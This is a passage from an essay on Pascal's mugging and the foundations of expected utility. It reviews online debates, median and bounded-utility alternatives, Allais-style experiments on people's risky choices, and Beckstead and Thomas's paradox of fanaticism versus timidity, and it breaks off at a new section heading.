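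Vaniver borrowed an example from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money, but nobody had any idea where to start. A huge prize is a reason to act only if the action changes the chance of winning it. This is sensible advice for a laboratory, but it helps less when the prize is unlimited, because then even the tiniest change in the chance is enough to justify acting.

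The critic answered that people have to settle a probability before they consider what follows from it, and that lowering it because they dislike the result of the calculation would be a "horrible violation of Bayesian principles". In September, Houshalter added that someone could exploit a person who did this. Suppose the evidence gives a flood one chance in a thousand, but a man calls it one in a million because he dislikes what the higher figure would oblige him to do. He would then estimate that a promise to pay 1,000 dollars if the flood comes costs him a tenth of a cent. He would sell that promise for a cent, although it is worth about a dollar.

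The rejoinder is right about floods but less convincing about muggers. Nobody knows the true chance that a stranger has magic powers, so it is hard to exploit a person who puts it very low. The size of the promise can also be evidence against it, as Laplace showed with his witnesses. Vaniver made a similar point with chess. A player who doubts that his opponent will let him checkmate in one move isn't rigging the probabilities, because he knows the opponent is trying to win.

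But the chess reply works only where there is an opponent. The critic thought that mugging-like hypotheses were everywhere and that most involved no mugger. Balfour's Pascal later encounters such a hypothesis on his way to the shops.

Vaniver's more general defence was that the mugging is a question about what we should do if something really weird happened, so nobody should be surprised if the answer is weird too. Another participant pointed out that a follower of Ptolemy could have said the same about awkward observations of the planets. Vaniver replied that the answer should be as strange as the question, and that a method that adds or removes strangeness is in trouble. For example, someone who fed a contradiction into a decision procedure and got back a single tidy number would have reason to worry about the procedure.

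### Intuition and very large numbers

Some people accept the result. Houshalter had spoken to someone who thought that our intuitions about big numbers are probably wrong and that we should follow the mathematics. This view has some merit, because few people can feel any difference between a trillion lives and a quadrillion, so a feeling that saving one number of lives isn't worth five dollars is poor evidence about the other. Yudkowsky said that it didn't feel to him as if 3^^^^3 lives were really at stake.

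Houshalter replied that we can't learn anything from the mathematics, because the sum over all such hypotheses does not converge. De Blanc had proved this under his assumptions, but his proof does not apply to someone who considers only a few hypotheses.

A second rejoinder is that people are also reluctant to gamble when the numbers are small enough to imagine. Suppose someone can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people, which would save two people on average. Two million is roughly the population of a large city, so someone who prefers to save the one person is unlikely to be failing to imagine the number. They may still be bad at judging a one-in-a-million chance, though, and a defender of expected utility could say that this explains their mistaken intuition.

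### How long is the long run?

In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter says the case for averaging is that it does best over an endless series of bets. Houshalter concludes that this justification fails for real people because they make a limited number of bets.

How badly the long-run argument fails depends on the odds. Suppose a bet costs 1 dollar and has one chance in ten of paying 20. After 100 such bets, a player has about a 94 per cent chance of being ahead, so the average becomes a useful guide fairly soon. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10^16 of paying. If he met a new mugger every second for 80 years, with the same independent chance each time, the odds against his ever being paid would still be about four million to one, so a human life is too short for the average payoff to matter to him.

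One commenter called this argument a straw man, saying that nobody defends expected utility that way. That is too harsh, because people often explain averaging by repetition. But the axioms of expected utility justify averaging without relying on repetition, so a critic who has refuted the long-run argument still has to say which axiom is wrong. When asked, Houshalter named the independence axiom.

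Another commenter thought that gamblers already have a better rule for finite lives. The Kelly criterion tells a gambler what fraction of his money to stake if he wants it to grow as fast as possible without going broke. With a chance p of winning b dollars for each dollar staked, the fraction is

(p(b + 1) − 1) / b

A man with 10 dollars should bet about a thousandth of a cent on one chance in 90,000 of winning 100,000 times his stake. (The commenter got a hundredth of a cent by making the odds ten times too long.) The fraction of his money he should bet is always smaller than his chance of winning, so at one chance in 10^16 he should never stake more than 1/10^16 of his money, however large the prize.

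The Kelly criterion, however, gives the same choices as maximising expected utility with Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm, so it is not a rival to expected utility and has the same weakness. If the mugger demands a whole dollar instead of a fraction of a cent, the man with 10 dollars should still pay once the prize in dollars is a number with about 460 trillion digits. That is far more money than could ever exist, but 3^^^3 is much larger still.

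*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends bets that will probably fail without relying on the bets being repeated. It acknowledges that having acted reasonably is little comfort to someone who has lost, but argues that what you could win is sometimes worth the risk. For example, a career spent trying to prevent a 1 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe can be worthwhile because so much is at stake. This is persuasive at 1 per cent, where people already accept similar odds for things they care about, but it doesn't show that a bet with a one in 10^16 chance of success is also worth taking.

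### Two more lifetimes for a 1 per cent risk

The March critic tried to show that expected utility goes wrong even without long odds. In the example, an all-powerful being called Omega sells tickets that each give the buyer two extra lifetimes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing him on the spot. The critic thought that someone maximising expected utility would keep buying tickets until he died.

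He wouldn't, if every lifetime is worth the same to him. With L lifetimes in hand, he should buy another ticket only if

0.99 × (L + 2) > L

which is true as long as L is below 198. After that, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything is worse than two more lifetimes are good. Starting with one lifetime, he buys 99 tickets and stops, with a 37 per cent chance of being alive to enjoy 199 lifetimes.

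The critic expected such an objection and suggested making the rewards grow. If each ticket doubles the lifetimes he has, the condition becomes 0.99 × 2L > L, which is always true, so he never stops.

| Tickets bought | Chance of being alive | Expected lifetimes if each ticket adds two | Expected lifetimes if each ticket doubles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 61 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
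| 99 | 37% | 74 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 200 | 13% | 54 | 2 × 10⁵⁹ |
| 500 | 0.7% | 7 | 2 × 10¹⁴⁸ |

The critic's argument depends on the doubling version. Without doubling, the maximiser accepts a 63 per cent risk of death for the chance of 199 lifetimes, a bold gamble that some people might take, and he knows when to stop. With doubling, he keeps buying tickets until he dies, which is certain to happen, although each purchase looked like an improvement. Planning ahead doesn't help, because buying one more ticket before stopping always looks better and never stopping is worth nothing, so no plan is best under the rule.

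Even this version depends on an assumption about utility, because the buyer goes on for ever only if every ticket raises the utility of what he has by a little over 1 per cent. If each doubling instead adds as much utility as his first lifetime, he stops after 98 tickets. The critic had proposed factorial growth, but if successive tickets multiply his lifetimes by 2, 3, 4 and so on, he still stops after roughly 125. To keep him buying, Omega would have to increase the rewards much faster, as Menger did with the St Petersburg game. No rate of increase would be enough if the buyer's utility has a ceiling.

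A more practical reader suggested living first and buying a ticket only when the current lifetime is nearly over. The buyer would then have a better chance of being alive at any later date than if he had never met Omega. This is the best response to the offer as the critic described it, though Omega could prevent it by setting an early deadline for buying tickets.

### Choosing by the middle outcome

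Houshalter's alternative was to choose the option with the best median outcome. This is the outcome at which the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome to the best, reach one half. If you pay the mugger, the median outcome is that you lose five dollars and nothing else happens. If you refuse, you keep your money, so under this rule you should refuse. Promising a larger prize makes no difference, because the prize is still above the median.

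Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, worked out the same idea in more detail. He pointed out that the rule needs only a ranking of the outcomes and gives an answer even for gambles that have no average. But it ignores disasters in the same way as prizes. A man offered a dollar to take a 49 per cent risk of death would accept if he applied the rule to that choice alone, because the median outcome is that he is alive with an extra dollar. A commenter imagined a plan that might produce one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. If the three are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony.

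The rule also performs worse than expected utility with Omega's tickets when it is applied to one choice at a time. Every ticket has a 99 per cent chance of success, so a median chooser always buys the next one, until he dies. He does this even in the version where each ticket adds only two lifetimes, in which the expected-utility maximiser stopped after 99 tickets.

Houshalter and Armstrong therefore both proposed applying the rule once, to a policy for a person's whole life. This helps a lot when there are many similar choices. Suppose a bet costs 20 pence and has a 30 per cent chance of paying a pound. A median chooser refuses a single bet because he would probably lose, but accepts 100 of them because the median result is 30 wins and a profit of 10 pounds. Armstrong showed that for independent bets of this kind, the median chooser's expected profit is never more than a pound below the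 maximiser's.

Choosing a policy works less well for rare disasters. In Armstrong's example, each trip without a seat belt carries a one in a million chance of a death that the belt would have prevented. Over 400,000 trips, the total risk is about 33 per cent, which is less than half, so the median chooser never buckles up. Armstrong replies that driving is only one of many dangers. If a person faces three million risks of this size, from traffic to ladders, he can ignore only about 693,000 of them before death becomes more likely than not, so he has to guard against the other 2.3 million. He then behaves sensibly more than three quarters of the time and still has almost an even chance of being killed, as Armstrong acknowledges.

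Armstrong hoped to lower this figure by adding injuries to the list. Light injuries are much more common than deaths, so someone who keeps his risk of any injury below one half will have a much smaller risk of dying. A commenter objected that the rule gives no reason to prefer an injury to a death once both are in the worse half of the outcomes. The commenter also gave the everyday example of house insurance. A fire is unlikely, and a family whose house burns down is badly off even if the insurer pays, so insurance doesn't improve the median outcome and the rule assigns it no value. Armstrong replied that a realistic life contains many more decisions, which would bring the median closer to the mean. They sometimes would, but uncertainty about the rest of the family's life gives the fire only a small effect on the median, and that effect is the same whether the family would lose a house or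 everything it owns.

A policy also has to be binding. With Omega's original tickets, the best median plan is to buy 68, which leaves a 50.5 per cent chance of surviving with 137 lifetimes. If the buyer survives and repeats the calculation, the best plan is to buy another 68. To avoid buying for ever, he has to stick to his original plan even though it is no longer the best one by his own rule.

Another participant in the March exchange showed why the median violates the independence axiom. Suppose a die roll wins you 1 dollar on four faces and loses you 5 on the other two. The median result is a gain of 1 dollar, so by the median rule you should prefer the bet to nothing. Now suppose you have only a two-in-three chance of getting your choice, and will otherwise lose 5 dollars. If you choose the bet, your chance of losing 5 dollars is 5/9, so the median is a loss of 5. If you choose nothing,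 the median is 0. Under the median rule, you would therefore take the bet on its own but reject it as part of the mixture, although the extra risk is the same either way. Houshalter accepted this, and argued that someone who settles all their choices in advance can violate the axiom without falling into a money pump.

Houshalter didn't think the median was the final answer, and suggested a compromise in the comments on Armstrong's post. An agent would average n randomly drawn possible outcomes, repeat this many times, and take the median of the averages. With n = 1 this is the median, and as n grows it approaches the mean. Houshalter said that n = 100 would roughly ignore anything with a chance below 1 per cent. For a single very large prize, the exact threshold is about 0.7 per cent, the chance at which the prize is as likely as not to appear in a batch of 100. The rule is therefore a form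 of small-probability discounting, and a household's one in a thousand risk of fire could still fall below the threshold.

The commenter who raised house insurance also objected that a median chooser refuses the mugger for the same reason that he doesn't wear a seat belt. There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the rule doesn't depend on any of them, so it gets the mugger right by a kind of accident, as about half of all random rules would.

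### A ceiling of 1,000

Most people who want to keep expected utility and refuse the mugger put a ceiling on utility, and LessWrong users were still posting about it in October 2025. Houshalter's objection is numerical. Suppose utility levels off at 1,000, so that saving 2,000 lives has only 0.001 per cent more utility than saving 1,000. You can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000 and a 1 per cent chance of saving nobody. The gamble has

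0.99 × 1.00001 = 0.9900099

times the utility of the certain rescue, so you should turn it down. Yet it saves 1,980 people on average and almost never fails. Houshalter calls this the exact opposite of the mugging. The ceiling was meant to make people ignore tiny chances, and instead it makes them indifferent to large rewards at any chance.

A commenter replied that Houshalter had set the ceiling far too low. The shape of the curve matters too. If utility rises smoothly towards 1,000 according to

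u = 1000 × (1 − e^(−lives/1000))

then 1,000 lives have a utility of 632 and 2,000 have 865, and the gamble is easily worth taking. On this curve, people start to refuse a 99 per cent chance of doubling the number saved at about 4,600 lives. With a ceiling of eight billion, roughly the present population of the world, they start to refuse at about 37 billion. That ceiling would still stop the mugger, because at one chance in 10^16 no promise of his could be worth even a millionth of a life.

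A higher ceiling therefore moves the problem to a range where few decisions are made, but doesn't remove it. Houshalter had already said this, and had added that the cap of 1,000 was only for illustration. On any bounded scale, the rule turns down a near-certain doubling at some point.

Another reply is that many people's utility is already bounded. The commenter who criticised the median rule proposed a test that uses two outcomes, such as keeping or losing five dollars, and some absurdly small probability. Your utility is bounded if no prize could be so wonderful, and no punishment so terrible, that you would give up the five dollars to swap that chance of the punishment for the same chance of the prize. Someone who always refuses at one chance in 10^16 can't think the gap between the best and worst outcomes is more than 10^16 times as important as five dollars. On this view, the refusal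 is a measure of the person's utility and not evidence against the expected-utility rule. Houshalter doubted that human utility is bounded, and cared about each additional life as much as the one before.

### What people dislike about the bet

The word "want" covers several reactions to Pascal's wager and the mugger's offer. A person who refuses might dislike the small chance of winning, the size of the prize, the person offering it, or what accepting would require. In simpler cases, these reactions can occur separately.

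| What someone may dislike | A case that isolates it | What the dislike may show |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny chance | An honest lottery with odds of one in 10^16 | People don't want to choose by averages |
| A huge prize | An even chance of a trillion-year life | Extra years add less and less utility |
| An invented promise | A stranger who says he will double your money tomorrow | The probability of winning is too high in the table |
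| Exploitation | A neighbour who will ask for more each time you pay | The table leaves out later demands |
| Changing one's own beliefs | A large, certain fee for taking a pill that makes you believe in God | The table leaves out a cost |

Only dislike of the honest lottery counts directly against averaging. The other reactions are reasons to change the numbers in the table and then apply the same rule. Pascal's unbeliever, for instance, had accepted even odds but feared what the treatment would do to his mind.

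Yudkowsky's mugger is a vivid example, but he provokes most of these reactions at once, so he is a poor test of any one of them. Someone who laughs at him may be laughing at his claim to have magic powers. A critic who wants to refute averaging should use the honest lottery instead, though people will probably disagree more about it, since many of them buy lottery tickets.

Many religious believers feel no reluctance. A Catholic who already goes to Mass loses nothing by agreeing with Pascal, and writers such as Rota and Jackson recommend wagering to others. Some secular writers are also comfortable with expected value. *Humanizing Expected Value* (2025), an EA Forum post that argues for taking it seriously when trying to do good, mentions the mugging and the St Petersburg game as real problems but says people often give them too much weight. So what "humans want" can't settle which rule everyone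 should follow. The March critic partly accepted this and called the whole dispute "entirely subjective".

### Maximising lives and maximising utility

The two sides were often talking about different rules. Under one rule, people should maximise the expected amount of some good, such as lives saved or happy days. The other, which the axioms support, requires only that some utility function fit all of a person's choices.

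Suppose a woman says that every life matters equally and that she wants to save as many as possible on average. She thinks there is one chance in a googol that Yudkowsky's mugger is telling the truth, and she refuses to give him five dollars. By her own rule she should have paid, so if she stands by her refusal after thinking it over, she doesn't want to follow that rule. The critic is right about her, and the definitional reply doesn't help her, because she said in advance what she was counting. But her refusal is consistent with the axioms, since a utility scale with a high ceiling fits both it and all her everyday choices.

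To challenge the axioms, a critic needs a set of preferences that no utility function fits, and Houshalter's two complaints together form one. The first is that it is wrong to give up large parts of one's future for a tiny chance of a huge prize. The second is that a 99 per cent chance of saving twice as many people is an "obviously good trade", however many people are involved. These trades compound like the gambles on thirty ever better prizes. If someone starts with one person saved for certain and accepts 2,000 doublings, independence and transitivity require him to prefer a chance of about one in 540 million of saving 2^2000 people to saving that one person for certain. If he rejects that gamble, he violates the axioms, whatever utilities we give to lives.

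This repeats the doubling version of Omega's tickets, with other people's lives in place of the buyer's own. It shows why Houshalter had to reject independence. It also makes the objection much narrower than the complaint that nobody wants to pay a mugger, because it requires a person to hold both views firmly at every scale. Defenders of the axioms can reply that someone who sees the conflict may decide that the 2,000th trade was not so obviously good.

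## What people choose in experiments, 1953 to today

When people see that their preferences conflict, some give up one of the preferences and others give up the axiom. Experimenters can measure how many do each, and can test the March critic's claim that most people would refuse Pascal's bet even after someone explained the calculation. The relevant experiments began with a problem on which Leonard Savage made conflicting choices.

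### Allais's two choices

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais presented imaginary choices to Savage, who was about to publish his own axioms. The best-known version, from Allais's 1953 article, offers prizes in francs. Savage later described it as a draw of one ticket from a hundred, which is the easiest way to follow it.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
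| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | Nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | 100 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | 500 million | Nothing |

The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D. Many people pick A, which makes them rich for certain. They then pick D, because a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large.

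These answers violate the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

Changing the utilities doesn't help. Let nothing have a utility of 0, 500 million a utility of 1, and 100 million a utility of u. Preferring A to B means that

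u > 0.10 + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.10

but preferring D to C means that 0.10 > 0.11u. No value of u satisfies both. A person who refuses to pay the mugger can say that the promised days have little utility for him, but a person who picks A and D has no such defence. This is why Vaniver asked for a counterexample of Allais's kind.

Savage himself at first made choices that violated his own axiom. He then looked at the eleven tickets that mattered, decided he would rather have the smaller prize for certain than risk it for the larger one, and changed his second answer from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought a reasonable person could keep both original answers, because only A offers certainty, which a prudent person may value.

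Allais and Savage also disagreed about what an experiment could show. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) reports that Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage saw the axioms as more general characterisations. The March critic's argument depends on a view closer to Allais's.

Allais's choices involve no chance smaller than one in a hundred, so they don't show what people would do with the critic's example, a one in 10^16 chance of an enormous prize. People who pick A give up a higher expected value (139 million francs for B) to avoid a small chance of getting nothing. This shows that people break independence when certainty is on offer.

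### Keeping the choice or the axiom

Savage had an unusual interest in agreeing with his own axiom, so his change of mind is weak evidence about other people. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's answers. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

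Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 volunteers, who earned an average of 13.05 euros. At first 60 volunteers broke the axiom, but 32 of them switched to obeying it after reading the argument for it. Another 33 of the other 87 stopped obeying it after reading the case for Allais. In the end 61 people broke the axiom, 50 of them in the way Allais had defended.

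Slovic and Tversky's result therefore holds up in a larger sample with real payments. It is still hard to say what these people wanted, because 65 of the 147 switched sides after reading one short argument. The argument for the axiom persuaded a larger share of its readers than the opposing argument did (53 per cent against 38 per cent), but fewer people read it.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the axioms before showing them any lotteries. Their 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University students, saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles and decided whether they wanted it to make their choices. Eighty-three per cent said yes to independence. Only 14 per cent accepted an opposite rule, under which people who prefer one lottery to another must prefer the mixture containing the one they like less. The experimenters had included this rule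 to catch people who would agree to anything.

The subjects then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to 30 dollars, and 75 per cent of those who had wanted to follow independence broke it at least once. When they saw the conflict, they could change their lottery choices, drop the rule or keep both. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, one in ten of whom received a bonus that depended on their choices.

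| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite rule, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

The remaining few per cent made some other change. In the laboratory, people who resolved the conflict between the axiom and their original choices were about twice as likely to keep the axiom as to keep the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as a sign that people would themselves consider many of their violations mistakes, though they do not claim this for violations in general.

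The online results cast doubt on that reading for independence. People who had accepted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit it just as often, and they were probably not correcting an error. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36 per cent against 17). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

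Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. People were clearly more willing to revise their choices to fit the real axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the rule that a third option shouldn't change a preference between two others. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the second result. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people regard their violations of independence as mistakes. But they suspect people may not recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when someone points it out, so this finding isn't good evidence that people reject independence either.

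How experimenters present an axiom may matter a great deal. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the opposite rules, whose presence could have made the axioms look good by comparison. They also laid out their lotteries so that people could see what they would miss by choosing one over the other. Their main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to 60 euros.

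They tested four axioms, including branch independence, the part of independence that Allais's choices violate. It requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when a prize they share, such as the one on tickets 12 to 100, is changed. Only 40 per cent of the Bonn subjects wanted their choices made according to this axiom, compared with 82 per cent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The experiments differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference caused the gap.

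Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person broke an axiom, broke it again after a chance to revise, and declined to endorse it. By this test, about 70 per cent of the clear violations across all four axioms were intentional and the rest were mistakes. Intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence. This is the best recent support for Allais, but clear violations made up only a quarter of the 948 patterns of behaviour that Herweg and colleagues classified, and most of the other patterns involved no violation.

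### What people pay for the St Petersburg game

Cramer was sure that no sensible person would pay 20 coins for the St Petersburg game. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that most people would pay much less. They gave 20 Duke University students 5 or 10 dollars each, waited a week so that the money would feel like their own, and invited them to bid for a game with a first prize of 1 dollar. The median bid was 1.75 dollars. Another 220 people, mostly newspaper readers, answered the same question without real money, and their median bid was 1.50 dollars. One of them bid 50,000 dollars, which shows that answers about imaginary money can be unreliable.

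Diminishing returns can't explain bids this low. Under Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, a person with 500 dollars should pay about 5.50 for this game. Doubts about whether anyone could pay the largest prizes don't explain the low bids either, since people also bid between 1.50 and 2 dollars for versions that stopped at a fixed maximum, even one with an expected value of 8.50. When Hayden and Platt collected comments from bidders, 41 per cent mentioned the chance of getting some particular result, such as breaking even. Only 3 per cent mentioned diminishing returns, and another 3 per cent mentioned distrust or limited funds.

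Hayden and Platt suggest that people value the game by its median prize, which lies between 1 and 2 dollars. Houshalter recommended the median as a rule of choice. Hayden and Platt also found that people bid more per game when they could play 10, 100 or 1,000 times, which fits their suggestion. The median result per game rises with repetition because a longer series is more likely to include a large prize.

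*On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) reports an experiment that fits the median less well. Thirty people at the University of Magdeburg decided whether to spend their own money on nine short versions of the game. Version N allowed up to N tosses. It paid 2 euros if heads first came on the first toss, 4 if on the second, and so on, doubling each time, and nothing if heads never came. Its expected value was N euros and it cost 25 cents less, so someone maximising expected value would have bought all nine. The experimenters picked one of each person's decisions at random and carried it out.

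| Maximum tosses | Price (euros) | Chance of a profit | People who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 2.75 | 38% | 80% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 44% | 63% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 22% | 53% |
| 6 | 5.75 | 23% | 43% |
| 7 | 6.75 | 24% | 27% |
| 8 | 7.75 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 8.75 | 12% | 17% |

The median prize is 2 euros in every version with more than two tosses, so someone who chooses by the median prize should refuse them all. Yet 80 per cent of the subjects paid for the third version and 63 per cent for the fourth. The chance of a profit doesn't fully explain the choices either, because it hardly changes between the fifth version and the eighth, while the share of people willing to pay falls from 53 per cent to 20.

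Cox and colleagues conclude that expected value describes these choices poorly, which is a weaker claim than saying that expected utility does. But logarithmic utility, the usual repair, doesn't fully explain the choices either. Someone with logarithmic utility and total wealth of 1,000 euros would buy the first eight versions and refuse only the ninth, whereas more than half of the subjects refused the sixth. They may have disliked risking more of their own money, or distrusted an average that depended increasingly on rare prizes. The experiment can't separate these reasons, because the price and the rarity of the top prize rise together.

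### Small chances, exaggerated or ignored

People don't simply ignore small chances, or nobody would buy lottery tickets. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a choice between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and one chance in a thousand of winning 5,000. The money was imaginary, and both options had the same expected value. Of the 72 people, 72 per cent chose the long shot. Its odds were almost eight times as long as one chance in 128, at which d'Alembert had thought nobody would willingly take such a bet.

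The same people became cautious when the sums were losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of 5 pounds and one chance in a thousand of losing 5,000, 83 per cent took the certain loss, much as people do when they buy insurance. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to people giving small probabilities more weight in their decisions than expected utility allows. They added that people find extremely small chances hard to grasp and may exaggerate or ignore them.

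The St Petersburg results look more like neglect of small chances. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, reports experimental support for the old conjecture that people disregard improbable events. Hayden and Platt object that people often exaggerate small chances, which ought to make the game's rare prizes more attractive. Both findings can be right, because Kahneman and Tversky's subjects saw a single small chance beside its prize, while in the St Petersburg game the small chances come at the end of a list that people may not finish reading.

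Many people want to gamble on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize, and more eagerly than the expected-utility rule would recommend if extra money matters less the more one has. This bears on the critic's claim that people don't want to gamble on tiny chances of huge prizes. A defender of the rule could argue that people who misjudge one in a thousand will judge one in 10^16 even worse, so their refusal of the mugger should count for little. The critic could answer that people who like long shots and still refuse this one must have a strong reason.

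### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to offer people Pascal's wager, the mugging or a tiny chance of saving very many lives, explain the calculation and record whether they still refuse. Leaving aside the rarest prizes in Hayden and Platt's St Petersburg games, the smallest chance in the experiments above is one in a thousand. The chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger is ten trillion times smaller. Nobody could honestly offer a money prize at those odds, because even a bet worth one euro on average would need a prize of 10^16 euros, many times the world's wealth.

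Experimenters could come closer to the mugger's offer than they have. For example, they could let each subject choose between a certain donation of 1 dollar to a charity and a one in a million chance of a donation of 2 million dollars. The second option would cost the experimenters an average of 2 dollars for each subject who chose it, and they could insure against having to pay the 2 million. This would be the honest lottery that the critic's argument requires, though the chance of winning would still be far higher than in the mugger's offer.

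Subjects would need to answer more than once, because many people in Osnabrück changed sides after a paragraph of argument. They would need to read the case for and against averaging, then choose again some weeks later. They would also need to say whether they would always accept a 99 per cent chance of doubling the number of lives saved, because the objection to the axioms depends on people accepting every such trade but refusing the long shot those trades lead to. Nobody has yet counted how many people hold both views, or how many would keep them after learning that they conflict.

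## What it costs to refuse such bets, 2013 to today

Houshalter's two complaints conflict only for someone who accepts the independence axiom, and Houshalter was willing to drop it. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis contains a similar conflict that doesn't depend on independence. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents this conflict as a series of trades with the devil.

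### The devil's tickets

God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. The man accepts. The devil then offers 100 years at a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998, and continues making offers, each with ten times as many years and 99.9 per cent of the previous chance.

| Trades made | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
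|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | Just under 1/2 |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | Just under 1/1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1/10^21 |

In the story, the man makes 50,000 trades with the devil in an hour and dies that night. Each trade looked like an improvement, yet hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed year of life for the last ticket.

The examples of the thirty prizes and the 2,000 doublings started from what people would give up for a guaranteed prize, then used independence to extend their answers to small chances. Here the man compares each pair of tickets directly, at their actual chances, so linking the first ticket to the last requires only transitivity. Someone who values certainty, as many of Allais's subjects did, might refuse the first trade, but he would not have that reason if he had started with the 0.999 ticket, which does not guarantee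 a prize.

That leaves three ways out.

- Fanaticism: any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough prize, however tiny the chance.
- Timidity: for some prizes, no larger prize makes up for even a slightly smaller chance of winning.
- Giving up transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

If the man isn't timid, the devil can move him from any sure good to any chance above zero through a series of trades, each offering a prize large enough to make up for a slightly smaller chance. If the man's preferences are also transitive, he prefers the last ticket to the sure good, which makes him a fanatic. The devil may need to multiply the years by more than ten each time, but the argument is otherwise the same.

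### Keeping every preference

Giving up transitivity lets the man keep every judgement he started with, but it exposes him to a money pump. He would pay a dollar to swap the 6,905th ticket for his original one, and the devil could then repeat the whole series of trades.

The traveller whose preferences among three cities ran in a circle seemed merely confused, whereas this man has a good reason for each preference. That makes his position more respectable but no safer. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their argument can reasonably make a reader more willing to do so.

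### Stopping near the ceiling

A timid man refuses one of the trades. The usual reason is bounded utility. If 10 billion years of happy life already have 99.95 per cent of the highest possible utility, no longer life is worth a 0.1 per cent smaller chance, because even the ceiling itself would be worth only

0.999 × 1 = 0.999

which is less than 0.9995. Under expected utility theory, timidity about some good and a ceiling on its utility always go together.

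The same ceiling affects choices that don't involve small chances. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | An hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | An hour and a second of misery |

If the utility of 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra years in B add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away. The bounded rule then favours A, although B offers an even chance of a life 10^70 times as long. A defender of the rule can again raise the ceiling, or doubt that anyone has useful intuitions about 10^80 years, but the dying man would rely on similar intuitions if he rejected the last ticket.

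A floor on utility is harder to defend than a ceiling, because it is hard to believe that extra years of agony come to matter less, though extra years of happiness may. Suppose 10 billion years of suffering are already close to the floor. Someone whose utility has this floor would rather face a 98 per cent chance of 10^80 years of suffering than a 99 per cent chance of 10 billion years.

A ceiling doesn't get rid of long shots either. Suppose everyone in a future utopia has a good life, and the historical records show that past generations did too. There is one chance in a million that the records are false and the past was terrible. The citizens can give everyone alive a modest benefit if the records are true, or give the same benefit to a few people if they are false. If the records are true, the world is already so near the ceiling that helping everyone might add only a billionth as much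 utility as helping those few people would if the records were false. The expected gain from the second plan is then

1/1,000,000 × 1 = 10^−6

against about 10^−9 for the first. The citizens would therefore follow a plan that is almost certain to help nobody, which is what they adopted a ceiling to avoid.

These examples use a ceiling on utility, but Beckstead and Thomas also find a problem with every timid theory. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new machine would save 10,000 if the raffle is won, but one time in a hundred it would malfunction and save only 999. This seems much better. The next machine saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions, and is better again. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks this is too risky compared with the original raffle must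 reject at least one of the changes, although each loses at most one life in an unlikely case and otherwise saves ten times as many.

### Lives nobody can affect

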